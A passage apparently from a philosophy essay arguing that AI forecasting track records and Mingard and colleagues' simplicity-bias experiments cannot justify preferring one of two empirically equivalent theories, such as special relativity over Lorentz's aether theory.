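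On other questions, AI systems will never have a track record. If two physical theories agree about everything observable, no forecasting tournament can include a question on which they differ. Even if an AI system won every Metaculus Cup, that would not give anyone a reason to trust its preference for special relativity over Lorentz's aether theory.

Mingard and colleagues' experiments are the most direct evidence that a preference for simplicity leads to correct answers, but they don't support using it to choose between theories that predict the same observations. They define a function by its answers to all 128 combinations of inputs, so two networks that always give the same answers count as having learned the same function, however different their parameters are. The experiments therefore test the preference only as a way of choosing between functions that give different answers somewhere.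 A realist who wants to apply it to theories that predict the same observations would have to find support elsewhere, and in these cases the debunker can still ask where the preference came from.
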